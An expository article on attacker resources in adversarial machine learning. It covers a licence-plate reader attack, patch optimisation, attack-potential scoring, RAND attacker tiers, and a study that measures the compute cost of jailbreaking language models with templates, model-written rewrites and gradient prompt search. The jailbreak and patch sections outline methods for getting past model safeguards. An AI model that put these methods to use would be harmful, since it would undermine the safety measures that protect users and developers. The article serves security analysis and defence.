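# Attacker capability in adversarial machine learning: skills, computing, software, time and what they cost

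## What limits someone who attacks a machine learning model

In an adversarial attack, someone gives a machine learning model an input designed to cause an error. The input may be an email that gets past a spam filter, a malicious program that a malware detector classifies as harmless, or a picture that an image classifier mislabels. Some attacks need little more than a printer, while others need a copy of the target model, labelled data and a lot of computing power.

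For example, two drivers might want to defeat a roadside camera with automated licence plate recognition (ALPR), software that finds the plate in an image and then reads its characters. One driver finds a pattern online whose maker says it confuses plate readers, prints it and mounts it around the plate. The other computes a new pattern to fool the exact software the camera uses.

The driver with the found pattern is hypothetical. The driver who computes has a real counterpart: Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, attacked fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader, for under $100. They collected 300 photographs of one car's plate in different places and lights, and one person marked the corners of the plate in all of them within several hours. A program then pasted a trial border around the plate in 240 of the pictures, in the right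 perspective, and adjusted the border over 100 passes to make fast-alpr read the plate badly. A print studio put the result on a heavy poster for roughly $50, the largest single cost. The pair mounted the poster behind the plate, so that it covered none of the plate itself. (Texas law restricts coverings and stickers on plates, and they argue that a border outside the plate is legal.)

With the border, fast-alpr's correct readings fell by 49 per cent across all the outdoor tests and by 60 per cent in full sun, but rose by 35 per cent at night with a camera flash. Kalidasu and Ganapathy had full access to the model's internals. They do not claim that the border would work on another plate, car or plate reader, so a stranger who printed a copy would have no good reason to expect it to work well.

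### How an attack works

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts the broad definition of an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. This covers perturbations, which are changes to pixels that no human would notice, and adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that cause errors when someone places them in a scene or pastes them into an image. The border around the plate is an adversarial patch with a hole in the middle.

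To compute such a pattern, an attacker usually relies on gradients. A model takes in numbers (for a photograph, the pixel values) and puts out scores for the possible answers. The gradient gives, for each input number, how much the model's error would change if that number went up slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's internal weights so that the error shrinks. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input so that the error grows. Battista Biggio, who showed an early version of this in 2013, described it to Communications of the ACM as "fighting machine learning with machine learning". Most of the research literature writes the attacker's problem like this:

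$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* the right answer, *δ* the alteration, *L* the model's loss (a measure of its error) and *ε* the largest alteration the rules allow. An attack program searches for a good *δ* by taking many small steps, each in the direction the gradient indicates.

All of this requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access has only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. If outputs are available, the attacker can send the model inputs, called queries, and learn a little about it from each answer. The attacker can also train or download a substitute model and find an input that fools it. Such an input often fools the target too, even when the two models differ in design and training data. Researchers call this transfer. An input that fools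 several substitutes at once tends to transfer better.

### What the attacker has, knows and may change

Chapter 9 of Warr's *Strengthening Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a practical book for engineers and security architects, describes what limits an attacker. The attacker's skills, software, hardware and time limit what an attack can achieve, as do knowledge of the target, access to it and freedom to alter the input. The resources needed range from very little, for someone who uses a patch shared online by another person, to a lot of hardware and an ensemble of models, for someone who computes a perturbation. Warr also warns defenders not to underestimate attackers who work alone.

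These claims need testing, and the plate border already complicates them. It is a custom attack, which should put it some way towards the costly end, yet it was cheap and used a single model. But it was cheap mainly because the attacker had the model's weights, which $100 does not normally buy.

It is useful to separate an attacker's resources (skill, computing, software and time) from knowledge and access, because they are limited in different ways. Warr's chapter *Attack Patterns for Real-World Systems* treats them as separate ways in which attacks differ, while *SoK* (2024), a survey of what adversaries know, counts data and computing resources as part of the attacker's knowledge. Anyone with a payment card can rent a processor, but the weights of a private model have to come from whoever holds them, and a leak immediately helps every attacker who gets a copy. Defenders can also restrict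 access, for example by capping queries, but they can't control how much money an attacker has.

In the technical literature, an attacker's "capability" usually means their influence over the data, not their resources. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, uses the term to cover whether the attacker can tamper with the training data or only with the inputs to the finished model, and which changes would make an input useless to the attacker. Malware, for example, must still work after it is disguised. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still uses the term this way, giving as an example the perturbation budget, the *ε* in the formula above. This budget limits changes to pixels, and it can be the same for a student with a laptop and a state intelligence agency.

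### Paying with one resource for another

An attacker who lacks one resource can often substitute another. Most simply, they can buy computing power, though its cost hardly matters in a small attack. Kalidasu and Ganapathy, for example, spent about half of their budget on ink and paper.

Software can substitute for skill. Biggio and Roli point to phishing kits, packages that break into vulnerable websites and hide fraudulent pages there, so that people with no particular skill can run the whole operation. In the plate experiment, commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the code from high-level requests. They also proposed the two techniques that made the border work, a correction for perspective and a penalty on abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels. When Kalidasu and Ganapathy removed the penalty, the attempt to make fast-alpr output a chosen false number failed almost completely.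 The software therefore supplied a good part of the expertise. It is less clear how little skill the person needs, since the two operators were able to design the tests and write up the results, and no novice tried the same thing.

An attacker who doesn't know a model's internals can query it instead, but this can take far more steps. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, report that white-box attacks on standard image benchmarks generally reach their best result within 100 or 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks on the same kind of task can easily take more than 100,000 queries. Black-box attackers have a further disadvantage because their queries go to the defender's machine, while gradient steps run on the attacker's own. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that many queries from one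 computer may arouse suspicion, and the service may then stop answering.

A driver trying to fool a police camera has a harder task, because the camera does not normally show passing motorists what it has read. An attacker who cannot query a model can develop the attack on a substitute and hope it transfers, or get hold of the real model. The second option can require skill in breaking into networks, which practice with gradients does not teach. CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, a study of conflict between top-tier states, suggests that attackers may need to break deep into a network long before they can defeat the machine learning defences inside it.

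### How the goal sets the price

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer. Kalidasu and Ganapathy tried both with the same car, budget and software. The untargeted border cut correct readings by about half. The targeted border produced the chosen false number 14 per cent of the time, even though that number differed from the true one by only two characters. The two figures measure different things, so their ratio means little, but a driver who wants someone else to be blamed clearly needs a better attack than one who only wants to avoid being identified.

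The success rate that the attacker needs matters just as much. Suppose a camera reads an ordinary plate 80 per cent of the time, and a border around the plate halves that to 40 per cent. A single camera then misses the car 60 per cent of the time, but the chance that five cameras along a trip all miss it is only about 8 per cent, if the readings are independent. That is close to useless for somebody who wants to avoid tracking. An attacker who can keep trying can accept a much lower success rate. For example, a person who wants to get one forbidden image onto a social network can fail many times, at least until the site closes the account.

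Attackers are also limited by how visible their changes can be. Gilmer and colleagues arrange attackers by what they may submit, from a change that nobody can detect, through any change that preserves the content, to any input at all. An example of the middle category is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match. The viewers want to see the match and will tolerate cropping and odd borders, so the pirate can alter the video crudely. Crude alterations can also take little effort to find. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the strongest defended model for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attempts at small perturbations, by drawing a line at a random angle across each digit. Without using the model's weights or gradients, they needed a median of six queries to cause an error.

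### How strong an attacker to assume

Kerckhoffs's principle, which cryptographers have followed since 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning, arguing that a defender should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, and should test against an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will take as long as the best attack requires.

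The main argument for this is that researchers kept proposing defences that stopped existing attacks, and other researchers kept breaking them with attacks adapted to the defence. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three papers on such attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. Random testing cannot replace these attacks. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. Carlini and colleagues also see little point in limiting the attacker's computing, since hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) similarly argues that lengthening an attack from one second to ten does not make a model more robust.

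It seems right to discount a defence that only adds seconds to an attack. It is much less obvious that we should discount one that stretches an attack from a day's work to a year's, since that would deter nearly everyone, even though the model would strictly be just as breakable.

Gilmer and colleagues looked at more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They could not find a real system where an attacker would have to keep the changes that small. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any weather. Defences also often make the model worse at its ordinary job, even when nobody attacks. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model was worth using only if attackers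 were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

They also discuss licence plates, where they think a computed pattern makes little sense. A misread plate on a traffic ticket only brings in a human reviewer, so a driver would do better with a clear spray, a retractable cover or fake mud. Eight years later, this objection is somewhat weaker. Police and businesses now use plate readers to track vehicles, and a wrong reading may go unnoticed in a database. Sprays and covers are also illegal, and an officer can see them. Mud is free, though, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy concede that a deliberate smear would be hard to tell from the result of an off-road trip.

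Ian Goodfellow, one of the discoverers of gradient attacks on deep networks, co-wrote both papers, and they conflict less than their tone suggests. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether anyone would bother with the attack. Carlini and colleagues ask whether a defence works at all, but they too want a threat model (a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do) to describe a realistic adversary when the motive is security. A model's failure against an infinitely thorough adversary with unlimited resources doesn't show whether ten people or ten million have the means to carry out the attack. For fast-alpr the number is probably large, because the software is open source. The experiment gives no figure for a commercial plate reader with secret weights, because Kalidasu and Ganapathy chose not to try their border on one, for fear of helping someone carry out a real attack.

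## How attacker effort is measured

Most research papers on adversarial examples report one measure of attacker effort, the distance between the altered input and the original. Researchers commonly measure this distance with one of three norms. For an image, the ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels changed, the ℓ2 norm gives the straight-line distance with each pixel as one dimension, and the ℓ∞ norm gives the largest change to any single pixel. The *ε* in the formula for the attacker's problem is a limit on one of these norms.

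The size of an alteration doesn't measure the attacker's work. A copied patch alters an image as much as the original does, even if the designer spent a week on it and the copier an afternoon. A small alteration can be very quick to find. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attack that could cut a leading image classifier's accuracy to about 2 per cent in as few as three gradient steps. Large alterations can be just as quick to make, like the lines that Gilmer and colleagues drew across handwritten digits.

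The distance between the original input and the altered one matters when the attacker has to hide the change from a person. Outside images, it is unclear what this distance means. In a record of network traffic, for example, a tiny numerical change might break the connection, while a large one might make no practical difference.

### Adding computing time to the distance

Sheatsley and colleagues thought it unrealistic to assume attackers with unlimited computing, since an attack that takes days is of little use in a real-time setting. They therefore added time to the budget:

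$$B(p, \theta, x) = \ell_p(x) + \theta \cdot T(x)$$

Here ℓ*p*(*x*) is the distortion of the adversarial example *x* under the chosen norm, *T*(*x*) is the computing time needed to produce it, and *θ* is the weight on time. Setting *θ* to 0 gives the usual measure, distortion alone, and setting it to 2 makes time count twice as heavily as distortion. Suppose one attack has a distortion of 0.2 and a time of 0.3, and another has a distortion of 0.3 and a time of 0.05. The first has the lower total when *θ* is 0 (0.2 against 0.3), but the second does when *θ* is 1 (0.35 against 0.5).

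Some attacks take longer than others partly because they compute much more at each step. An ordinary gradient attack computes the gradient of one number, the loss. Others compute the gradient of the score for every possible answer. These gradients form a table called the Jacobian, and the computation required grows with the number of inputs multiplied by the number of answers. With ten possible answers, these attacks compute roughly ten gradients at each step, while an ordinary attack computes one.

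Sheatsley and colleagues split eight well-known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss function and the way each step is chosen. They recombined the parts into 576 attacks, 568 of them new, and ran them on seven datasets that included handwritten digits, phishing websites, malware and network intrusions. For each budget, they recorded the lowest model accuracy any attack achieved. They ranked every attack by how close it stayed to that result across all budgets.

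The effect of counting time on the ranking of attacks depended on the norm. On handwritten digits under ℓ0, the ranking that ignored time poorly predicted the ranking once time had any weight. Under ℓ2, the two rankings diverged gradually as the weight rose. Under ℓ∞, the ranking hardly changed, which surprised the researchers. With more weight on time, the ranking on one dataset also predicted the ranking on another less well. No attack was best at every budget, and a defence could completely change the order. In one comparison that ignored time, the ten best attacks on an undefended digit classifier had a median rank of 445th on a defended one.

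So a test that ignores time can pick the wrong attack as the most dangerous, at least under some norms. The weight given to time is harder to interpret. It sets how much distance counts as equal to a given amount of time, and Sheatsley and colleagues try a range of weights without deriving any of them from a real attacker's circumstances. The driver with a poster around the plate doesn't much mind a larger distortion or an overnight wait for the computer. Most of the 576 attacks also settled in fewer than 100 steps, on a machine with four data-centre processors, so computing time would seldom stop an attacker. The extended budget seems most useful where the attacker has a deadline, such as when altering network traffic as it passes.

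### Counting operations

The number of seconds an attack takes depends on the machine. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a model performs. They study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce material its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreak tests usually report the share of requests that succeed within a fixed number of queries. If the limit is ten, a model that complies on the first query and one that complies only on the tenth both show a 100 per cent success rate for the attacker. Cryptographers have long preferred to state a work factor, the amount of computing needed to break a system, and Ehghaghi and colleagues want a similar measure for language models.

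Their accounting starts from a standard approximation. When a model with *N* parameters (the numbers in its weights) reads or writes *L* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it performs about

$$C_{\text{fwd}} \approx 2NL$$

operations. Computing a gradient adds about twice as much again. They apply this to three types of attack:

- **Templates** put the request into ready-made wording, so each try costs one answer from the target.
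- **Model-written refinement** uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, which adds the cost of running that model.
- **Gradient search** needs the target's weights. Each step computes a gradient and then tries 128 candidate changes to the prompt.

A separate judge model reads every answer and decides whether the attack worked, and its operations count towards the total. For gradient search the cost of one step is

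$$c \approx (128 + 3) \cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

where *M* is the target and *J* the judge. The first term covers the candidates and the gradient, the second the target's answer and the third the judge's reading. A template step has only the last two terms.

The experimenters then draw a risk-compute curve. They allow the attack one query, then two, then four and so on up to ten. For each limit, they plot the average number of operations per request against the share of requests that have succeeded. An attempt stops as soon as it succeeds, so easy requests add little to the average. The main measure is the number of operations at which the success rate first reaches 50 per cent.

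Ehghaghi and colleagues ran this on ten open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each configuration. Their main test set was HarmBench, a collection of 200 harmful requests. One of the models was Tulu3-8B-RLVR, an 8-billion-parameter model whose last training stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| Attack on Tulu3-8B-RLVR | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success | Success within ten queries |
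|---|---|---|
| Templates | 25.7 | 90% |
| Model-written refinement | 72.4 | 79% |
| Gradient search | 503.6 | 54% |

The cheapest attack also worked most often. Gradient search cost about twenty times as much, required the model's weights and worked least often. But it ran for only ten steps, which is very few compared with the 100 or 1,000 that Carlini and colleagues give for images. A longer search might succeed more often but would also cost more.

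Operation counts show some differences more clearly than success rates do. An earlier version of the same model, trained only to imitate example answers, took 52.4 trillion operations to break with templates, so the later training roughly halved the computation an attacker needed. Extra safety training on another model, Qwen3-4B, raised the number of operations needed with templates only from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion. It also made gradient search easier, which reached 50 per cent success against the safety-trained version at 189 trillion operations but never did so within ten steps against the original.

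An attack that never reaches the 50 per cent line is recorded as needing infinite effort, even if it often works. Ehghaghi and colleagues give gradient search against the original Qwen3-4B an infinite score, although it succeeded on 36 per cent of requests and may be useful to an attacker who can try several. Sheatsley and colleagues had the same problem when they ranked attacks by the distortion needed to push accuracy below 1 per cent. Two well-known attacks removed most of the accuracy with almost no distortion but never pushed it below 1 per cent, so their scores were also infinite. Ehghaghi and colleagues avoid the problem by also reporting the average success per operation.

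A bigger problem is that the count includes the judge's computing, which a real attacker can avoid by reading the answer. Going by the average lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues give, the judge reads about 2,000 tokens at each step while the target writes about 250. The judge and Tulu3 both have 8 billion parameters, so the judge does nearly nine tenths of the computing in a template step. Without the judge, a gradient step takes about fifty times as much computing as a template step, rather than about seven times. The twentyfold gap therefore probably understates how much less computing templates need.

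The totals are also hard to reconcile with those lengths. By the formula, an 8-billion-parameter judge needs 32 trillion operations to read 2,000 tokens, which is more than the 25.7 trillion reported for the whole template attack. Either the stated lengths are too high or the totals are too low, by a factor of perhaps four. Characters may have been counted as tokens, which would produce an error of about that size, but this is a guess. If the same error affects all three attacks, the ratios between their totals are still correct.

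### From operations to dollars

Ehghaghi and colleagues give running times on a single L40S, a graphics processor (GPU) made for data centres, but no prices. Their gradient runs took 3 to 10 hours for 200 requests, or 0.9 to 3 minutes per request. The template and refinement runs took half an hour to an hour, or 9 to 18 seconds per request.

Rental prices differ between providers and change often, so the table uses two assumed rates, $1 and $4 an hour.

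| Attack | GPU time per request | Cost at $1 an hour | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates or refinement | 9–18 seconds | 0.25–0.5 cents | 1–2 cents |
| Gradient search | 0.9–3 minutes | 1.5–5 cents | 6–20 cents |

Even the slowest of these gradient attempts would cost less than a dollar on any GPU priced below $20 an hour, so the exact price makes little difference to the conclusion.

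Converting from measured time is safer than converting from the count of operations. If gradient search performs some 500 trillion operations in three minutes, it runs at fewer than 3 trillion a second, a small fraction of the rated speed of such processors. Much of the time presumably goes on moving data around, and Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their count ignores memory bandwidth and delays. Gradient search also needs about twenty times as many operations as the less demanding attacks, but only six to ten times as much GPU time, assuming the shortest runs of each kind correspond to each other and so do the longest.

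The gap between half a cent and five cents hardly matters to someone who wants one forbidden answer. If that person's time is worth $30 an hour, spending a minute reading the answer costs 50 cents, ten times as much as the slowest gradient attempt with computing at $1 an hour. The gap matters more in bulk, since a million requests would cost up to $5,000 with templates and up to $50,000 with gradient search. It also matters more for larger models. The slowest gradient attempt on a target a hundred times the size would cost about $5 by the 2*NL* rule, if the attacker had the target's weights and enough machines to hold them.

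Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender could do as much good by making attacks expensive as by making them fail. This is right in principle, but raising the computing cost of a template attack from half a cent to $50 would mean multiplying it by ten thousand. None of the training methods in their experiments comes near that increase; the safety training on Qwen3-4B, for example, added about 16 per cent.

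These costs in cents leave out most of what an attacker would actually pay:

- **Labour.** Someone has to choose the attack, get the software running and decide whether the answers are any use. On a defended system this can take an expert many hours.
- **Failed attempts.** The averages do include refusals within the ten queries. They exclude methods that never worked, bugs, and the targets an attacker tried and gave up on.
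- **Access to the weights.** The price of gradient search assumes that the attacker already has them. Ehghaghi and colleagues also took prompts they had optimised on a model with half a billion parameters and tried them on an 8-billion-parameter one. They succeeded on 15 per cent of HarmBench requests, and further search on the small model soon stopped helping, so computing was a poor replacement for access.
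- **The risk of being caught.** An attacker who tries templates on a commercial service may lose the account, as well as paying for the queries.

### Attack potential

Laboratories that certify security products under the Common Criteria use a rating that covers several of these missing factors. In this international scheme, a manufacturer claims a level of protection and an independent evaluator tries to break the product. The evaluator then rates the effort each successful attack needs, which the scheme calls attack potential.

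Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual for evaluators, lists five factors of attacker effort. Elapsed time ranges from less than a day to more than six months. The expertise needed may be that of a layman, someone who knows the type of product, an expert in the underlying methods, or several experts in different fields. Knowledge of the target ranges from public information to secrets that only a few people hold. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many samples of the product the attack uses up. Equipment may be standard, specialised or made to order. According to the manual, attackers can often substitute one factor for another, such as expertise for time.

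Each level carries points, and the evaluator adds them up. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, lists maximums for four of the factors, with up to 19 points for time, 8 for expertise, 11 for knowledge and 10 for opportunity. The total places the attack on a scale of basic, enhanced-basic, moderate, high and beyond high. A product that passes at the second-highest level of testing resists attackers of moderate potential, though an attacker with high potential may still succeed.

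The factors also apply to face and fingerprint readers. To fool one, an attacker might hold up a photograph, wear a mask or copy somebody's finger. A photograph takes a layman a few minutes with standard equipment, whereas a realistic mask might take a skilled maker weeks. The window of opportunity also varies. A thief with a stolen phone can try fake fingers in private until the phone locks, but a traveller at a border gate gets perhaps two attempts with an officer nearby. Using the same fake finger would therefore require a higher attack potential at the gate than on the phone, even though making it took no extra work.

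The next table applies the scheme to two attacks on a commercial plate reader with secret weights. The ratings are illustrative and do not come from any laboratory.

| Factor | Patch downloaded from the internet | Custom attack on an ensemble of substitute models |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than a day | Two weeks to a month |
| Expertise | Layman | Expert |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | Public |
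| Window of opportunity | Easy | Easy |
| Equipment | Standard | Standard |

The two attacks differ only in time and expertise. The custom attack uses public models, so it needs no secret information, and the attacker can do nearly all the work at home before driving past a camera. Equipment is rated standard for both, assuming one rented GPU is enough. A very large ensemble might raise the rating to specialised, for which the manual's example is hundreds of PCs linked over the internet.

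An attacker might instead steal the plate reader's weights and compute a border as Kalidasu and Ganapathy did for fast-alpr. The attack would then be easier, but if only a few people at the company had access to the weights, knowledge of the target would score 11 points, more than the 8 for needing several kinds of expert. The scheme therefore gives many points for access, which a count of operations leaves out. Computing hardly affects the score. Nine seconds and three minutes on a GPU both count as less than a day on standard equipment, so the difference between templates and gradient search would not show in the score.

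The downloaded patch shows a weakness in the method, which rates attacks that work but does not account for how often they work. The patch's very low score is justified only if the patch does fool this reader. A border that only occasionally produces the chosen false number is neither a clear success nor a clear failure. To use attack potential for machine learning, an evaluator would first have to choose a success rate and then estimate the effort needed to reach it.

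It is also unclear whose effort to count. The manual counts the work of both creating an attack and carrying it out, and assumes that the evaluator ends up with a script that somebody could follow on another copy of the product. Anyone who follows the script skips most of that work. For smartcards, evaluators score the two stages separately. According to GlobalPlatform, finding an attack earns 1 point if it takes less than a day and 6 if it takes more than four months, while repeating it earns 3 and 10 points for the same periods. An attack that stays slow to repeat therefore gets a higher difficulty score than one that was only slow to find. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) sets out this kind of rating for certification in the European Union. Separate scores would also suit the downloaded patch, which may have taken weeks to design but requires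 only a printer to use.

The points are a matter of judgement. The Common Criteria manual says that its example values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. According to the manual, a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire more skill and better equipment, but it is difficult to turn motivation into a probability that anyone will attack.

### Tiers of attacker

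Another approach is to rate attackers and then work out which attacks they could carry out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the policy research organisation RAND (2024), examines how someone might steal the weights of the most advanced AI models. It sorts operations into five tiers of "operational capacity", which combine money, expertise, staff, infrastructure and any access the attacker already has. Operations in each tier can do everything that those in lower tiers can.

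The five tiers run from the least capable operations to the most capable. The third is a mixed group that includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. The fifth consists of top-priority operations by the most capable states. Such an operation may have the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of published work, who spend several years and up to $1 billion on a single target. The two people who made the plate border would be near the bottom of this scale.

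The researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Experts then helped score how feasible each method was for each tier of attacker, from 1 to 5. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the bottom three tiers but feasible for at least one of the top two. The experts disagreed much more about the top two tiers than about the others, which is understandable because states keep their methods secret. They agreed that nobody could be very sure about the methods specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers.

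For adversarial attacks, the tiers are mainly useful for estimating the cost of access. Ehghaghi and colleagues can estimate the cost of gradient search at a few cents because they already have the model's weights. RAND considers who could get weights that a model's owner is trying to keep secret. If the owner has published the weights, as with fast-alpr, anyone can get them and the tiers don't matter.

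RAND warns against judging an attack by its full price. For example, one might estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way to take control of a computer through the Chrome browser, but a state that already has such a tool can reuse it for far less. The price therefore depends on what the attacker has already built, so an operation that is routine for an intelligence agency can be too expensive for a newcomer.

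A single scale also hides differences in the kind of skill. The top tier has people with experience in cybersecurity, spying and physical operations, but an attacker can be excellent at all three and know little about gradients. Many machine learning researchers could compute an ensemble attack in a week but wouldn't know how to break into a company. RAND says the scale is a simplification. It scores each method by the most capable actor in a tier, so the typical member may be able to do less than the score suggests.

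*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five tiers to the theft of techniques and design knowledge. The experts consulted for it rated methods that exploit people and poor procedures as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers, because employees reveal information in casual conversation and at conferences. An attacker who wants to know which type of model a plate reader uses, to choose similar substitutes, may only need to ask one of its engineers. Weights are much harder to pass on in conversation, but they can also leak. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. After a leak like that, even an attacker in the lowest tier can download what previously took a break-in to obtain.

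## Shared patches and other reusable attacks

Kalidasu and Ganapathy computed their border from photographs of a single plate, so a copy would be of little use to another driver. An attack is worth copying when it works in scenes its maker has never seen. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) showed how to make a printed sticker that causes an image classifier to classify a photograph as a toaster, largely regardless of what else is in the photograph.

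### How to make a patch for any scene

The usual attack alters one particular image. Brown and colleagues instead looked for a patch that does well on average, over many photographs and many ways of placing the patch in them:

$$p^{*} = \underset{p}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\,r,\,l}\big[\log P\big(k \mid A(p, x, r, l)\big)\big]$$

Here *p* is the patch, *p*\* the best one, and *k* the answer the attacker wants, such as "toaster". The program randomly picks a photograph *x*, a rotation and size *r*, and a position *l* in the picture. The function *A* rotates and resizes the patch and pastes it over part of the photograph. *P* is the probability that the classifier then gives to *k*, and 𝔼 means the average over all these random choices. There is no *ε* to keep the change small, so the patch may contain any colours, but it covers only part of the picture.

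Taking the logarithm gives a higher score to patches that work everywhere than to patches that work very well in only one place. Suppose one patch gets a probability of 0.99 in a kitchen and 0.01 in a street, while another gets 0.5 in both. The second patch scores higher because its average logarithm is about −0.7, compared with about −2.3 for the first.

An attack program finds the patch in a loop:

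1. It picks some photographs at random, and a random position, rotation and size for each.
2. It pastes the current patch into them and runs the classifier.
3. It computes the gradient of the "toaster" score with respect to the patch's pixels.
4. It changes those pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and starts again with new photographs and positions.

The random placements are essential. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tested patches inside three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes. Patches optimised without random transformations had almost no effect once the viewpoint changed. Varying the geometry (rotation, perspective, size and position) produced most of the improvement, while adding only blur or camera noise barely helped.

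Brown and colleagues printed their patch on a standard colour printer and put it on a table next to a banana. The image classifier VGG16 had labelled the scene a banana with 97 per cent confidence, but after they added the patch it labelled the scene a toaster with 99 per cent confidence. In digital tests, which used 400 photographs for each patch size, the patch worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. They think the patch worked better because a classifier must give one answer for a photograph that may contain several things, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous object, and the patch is more conspicuous to it than any real object.

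The researchers included VGG16 itself when they optimised the patch for the banana test. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app that they had not used in the optimisation, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. They had not adjusted its colours for printing, which may partly explain the weaker result.

They also wrote that once somebody has made such a patch, it could spread across the internet for other attackers to print. The paper includes a printable copy, with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

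### What each further use costs

Let *F* be the cost of creating an attack, *n* the number of times people use it and *m* the cost of one more copy. All the uses together cost *F* + *nm*, so the average cost per use is

$$c(n) = \frac{F}{n} + m$$

Suppose a patch takes 60 hours of an expert's time at $45 an hour, plus $300 of rented computing, so *F* is $3,000, and that printing and attaching each copy costs $5. These assumed figures show how the formula behaves.

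| Number of uses | Share of the creation cost | Average cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | $3,005 |
| 10 | $300 | $305 |
| 100 | $30 | $35 |
| 1,000 | $3 | $8 |
| 10,000 | $0.30 | $5.30 |

The average matters to a group that shares its costs or to someone who wants to sell patches. A stranger who downloads a free patch pays $5 even if only one other person has ever used it, because the designer has already spent the $3,000.

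Likewise, only the designer needs skill, computing and access to the model. The designer needs the model's weights to compute gradients, a processor to run the optimization loop and enough knowledge to fix the loop when it goes wrong. Anyone who later uses the resulting image file only has to print the patch at a sensible size and put it where the camera will see it.

But the last user also can't test the patch on the target in advance, and wouldn't know how to repair it. If each use succeeds with probability *s*, the average cost per success is (*F*/*n* + *m*)/*s*, assuming a failure costs nothing extra. With 1,000 uses and a success rate of 10 per cent, that is $80. At 2 per cent it is $400, still much less than the price of a custom patch. The low average is less reassuring for a person with one target and one chance, because the patch either works on that target or doesn't.

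### Models the patch was not made for

To estimate *s*, we need tests of finished patches on unfamiliar models. In *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), Pintor, Angioni and colleagues published ten patches, each designed to make a classifier report a particular object, such as a banana or a sock. They optimised each patch against three older classifiers at once, then pasted it into 5,000 photographs at random positions and angles and ran the results through 127 models. Each patch covered about 5 per cent of the picture.

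| Classifier | Used to make the patches | Correct without a patch | Correct with a patch | Gave the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |

An attacker who needs a particular wrong answer from an unfamiliar model would succeed with these patches only about 2 to 11 per cent of the time. The patches are more effective if any error will do. They made the last three classifiers in the table misclassify between 27 and 41 per cent of the images they had been getting right. The patches' design does not account for all of these errors, since any square pasted over a photograph may hide the object being classified.

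These success rates leave out some of the patches' influence. On Inception v3, the chosen answer was among the five most likely in 32 per cent of pictures. That would be useful to someone who wanted to improve the patch, but not to someone who could only print it. Pintor and colleagues suggest that ready-made patches could save time as a starting point for other attacks.

Object detectors, which have to find each object in a picture as well as name it, seem to be harder targets. Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, made repeating patterns to hide a person from a detector and had them printed on shirts. One person wore each shirt outdoors, two metres from a phone camera, for about six seconds of video. He also downloaded three papers on adversarial clothing, took screenshots of the designs and printed those on shirts. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector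 missed the wearer.

| Shirt | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niederhut's pattern made for YOLOv2 | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Niederhut's pattern made for YOLOv3 | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Each of the three copied designs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 are successive versions of the same detector, yet the first pattern was useless against YOLOv3. The copied designs did no better than a checkerboard. In their designers' own physical tests, two of them had hidden the wearer from YOLOv2 about 63 and 50 per cent of the time. The third's designers had tested it only on a computer.

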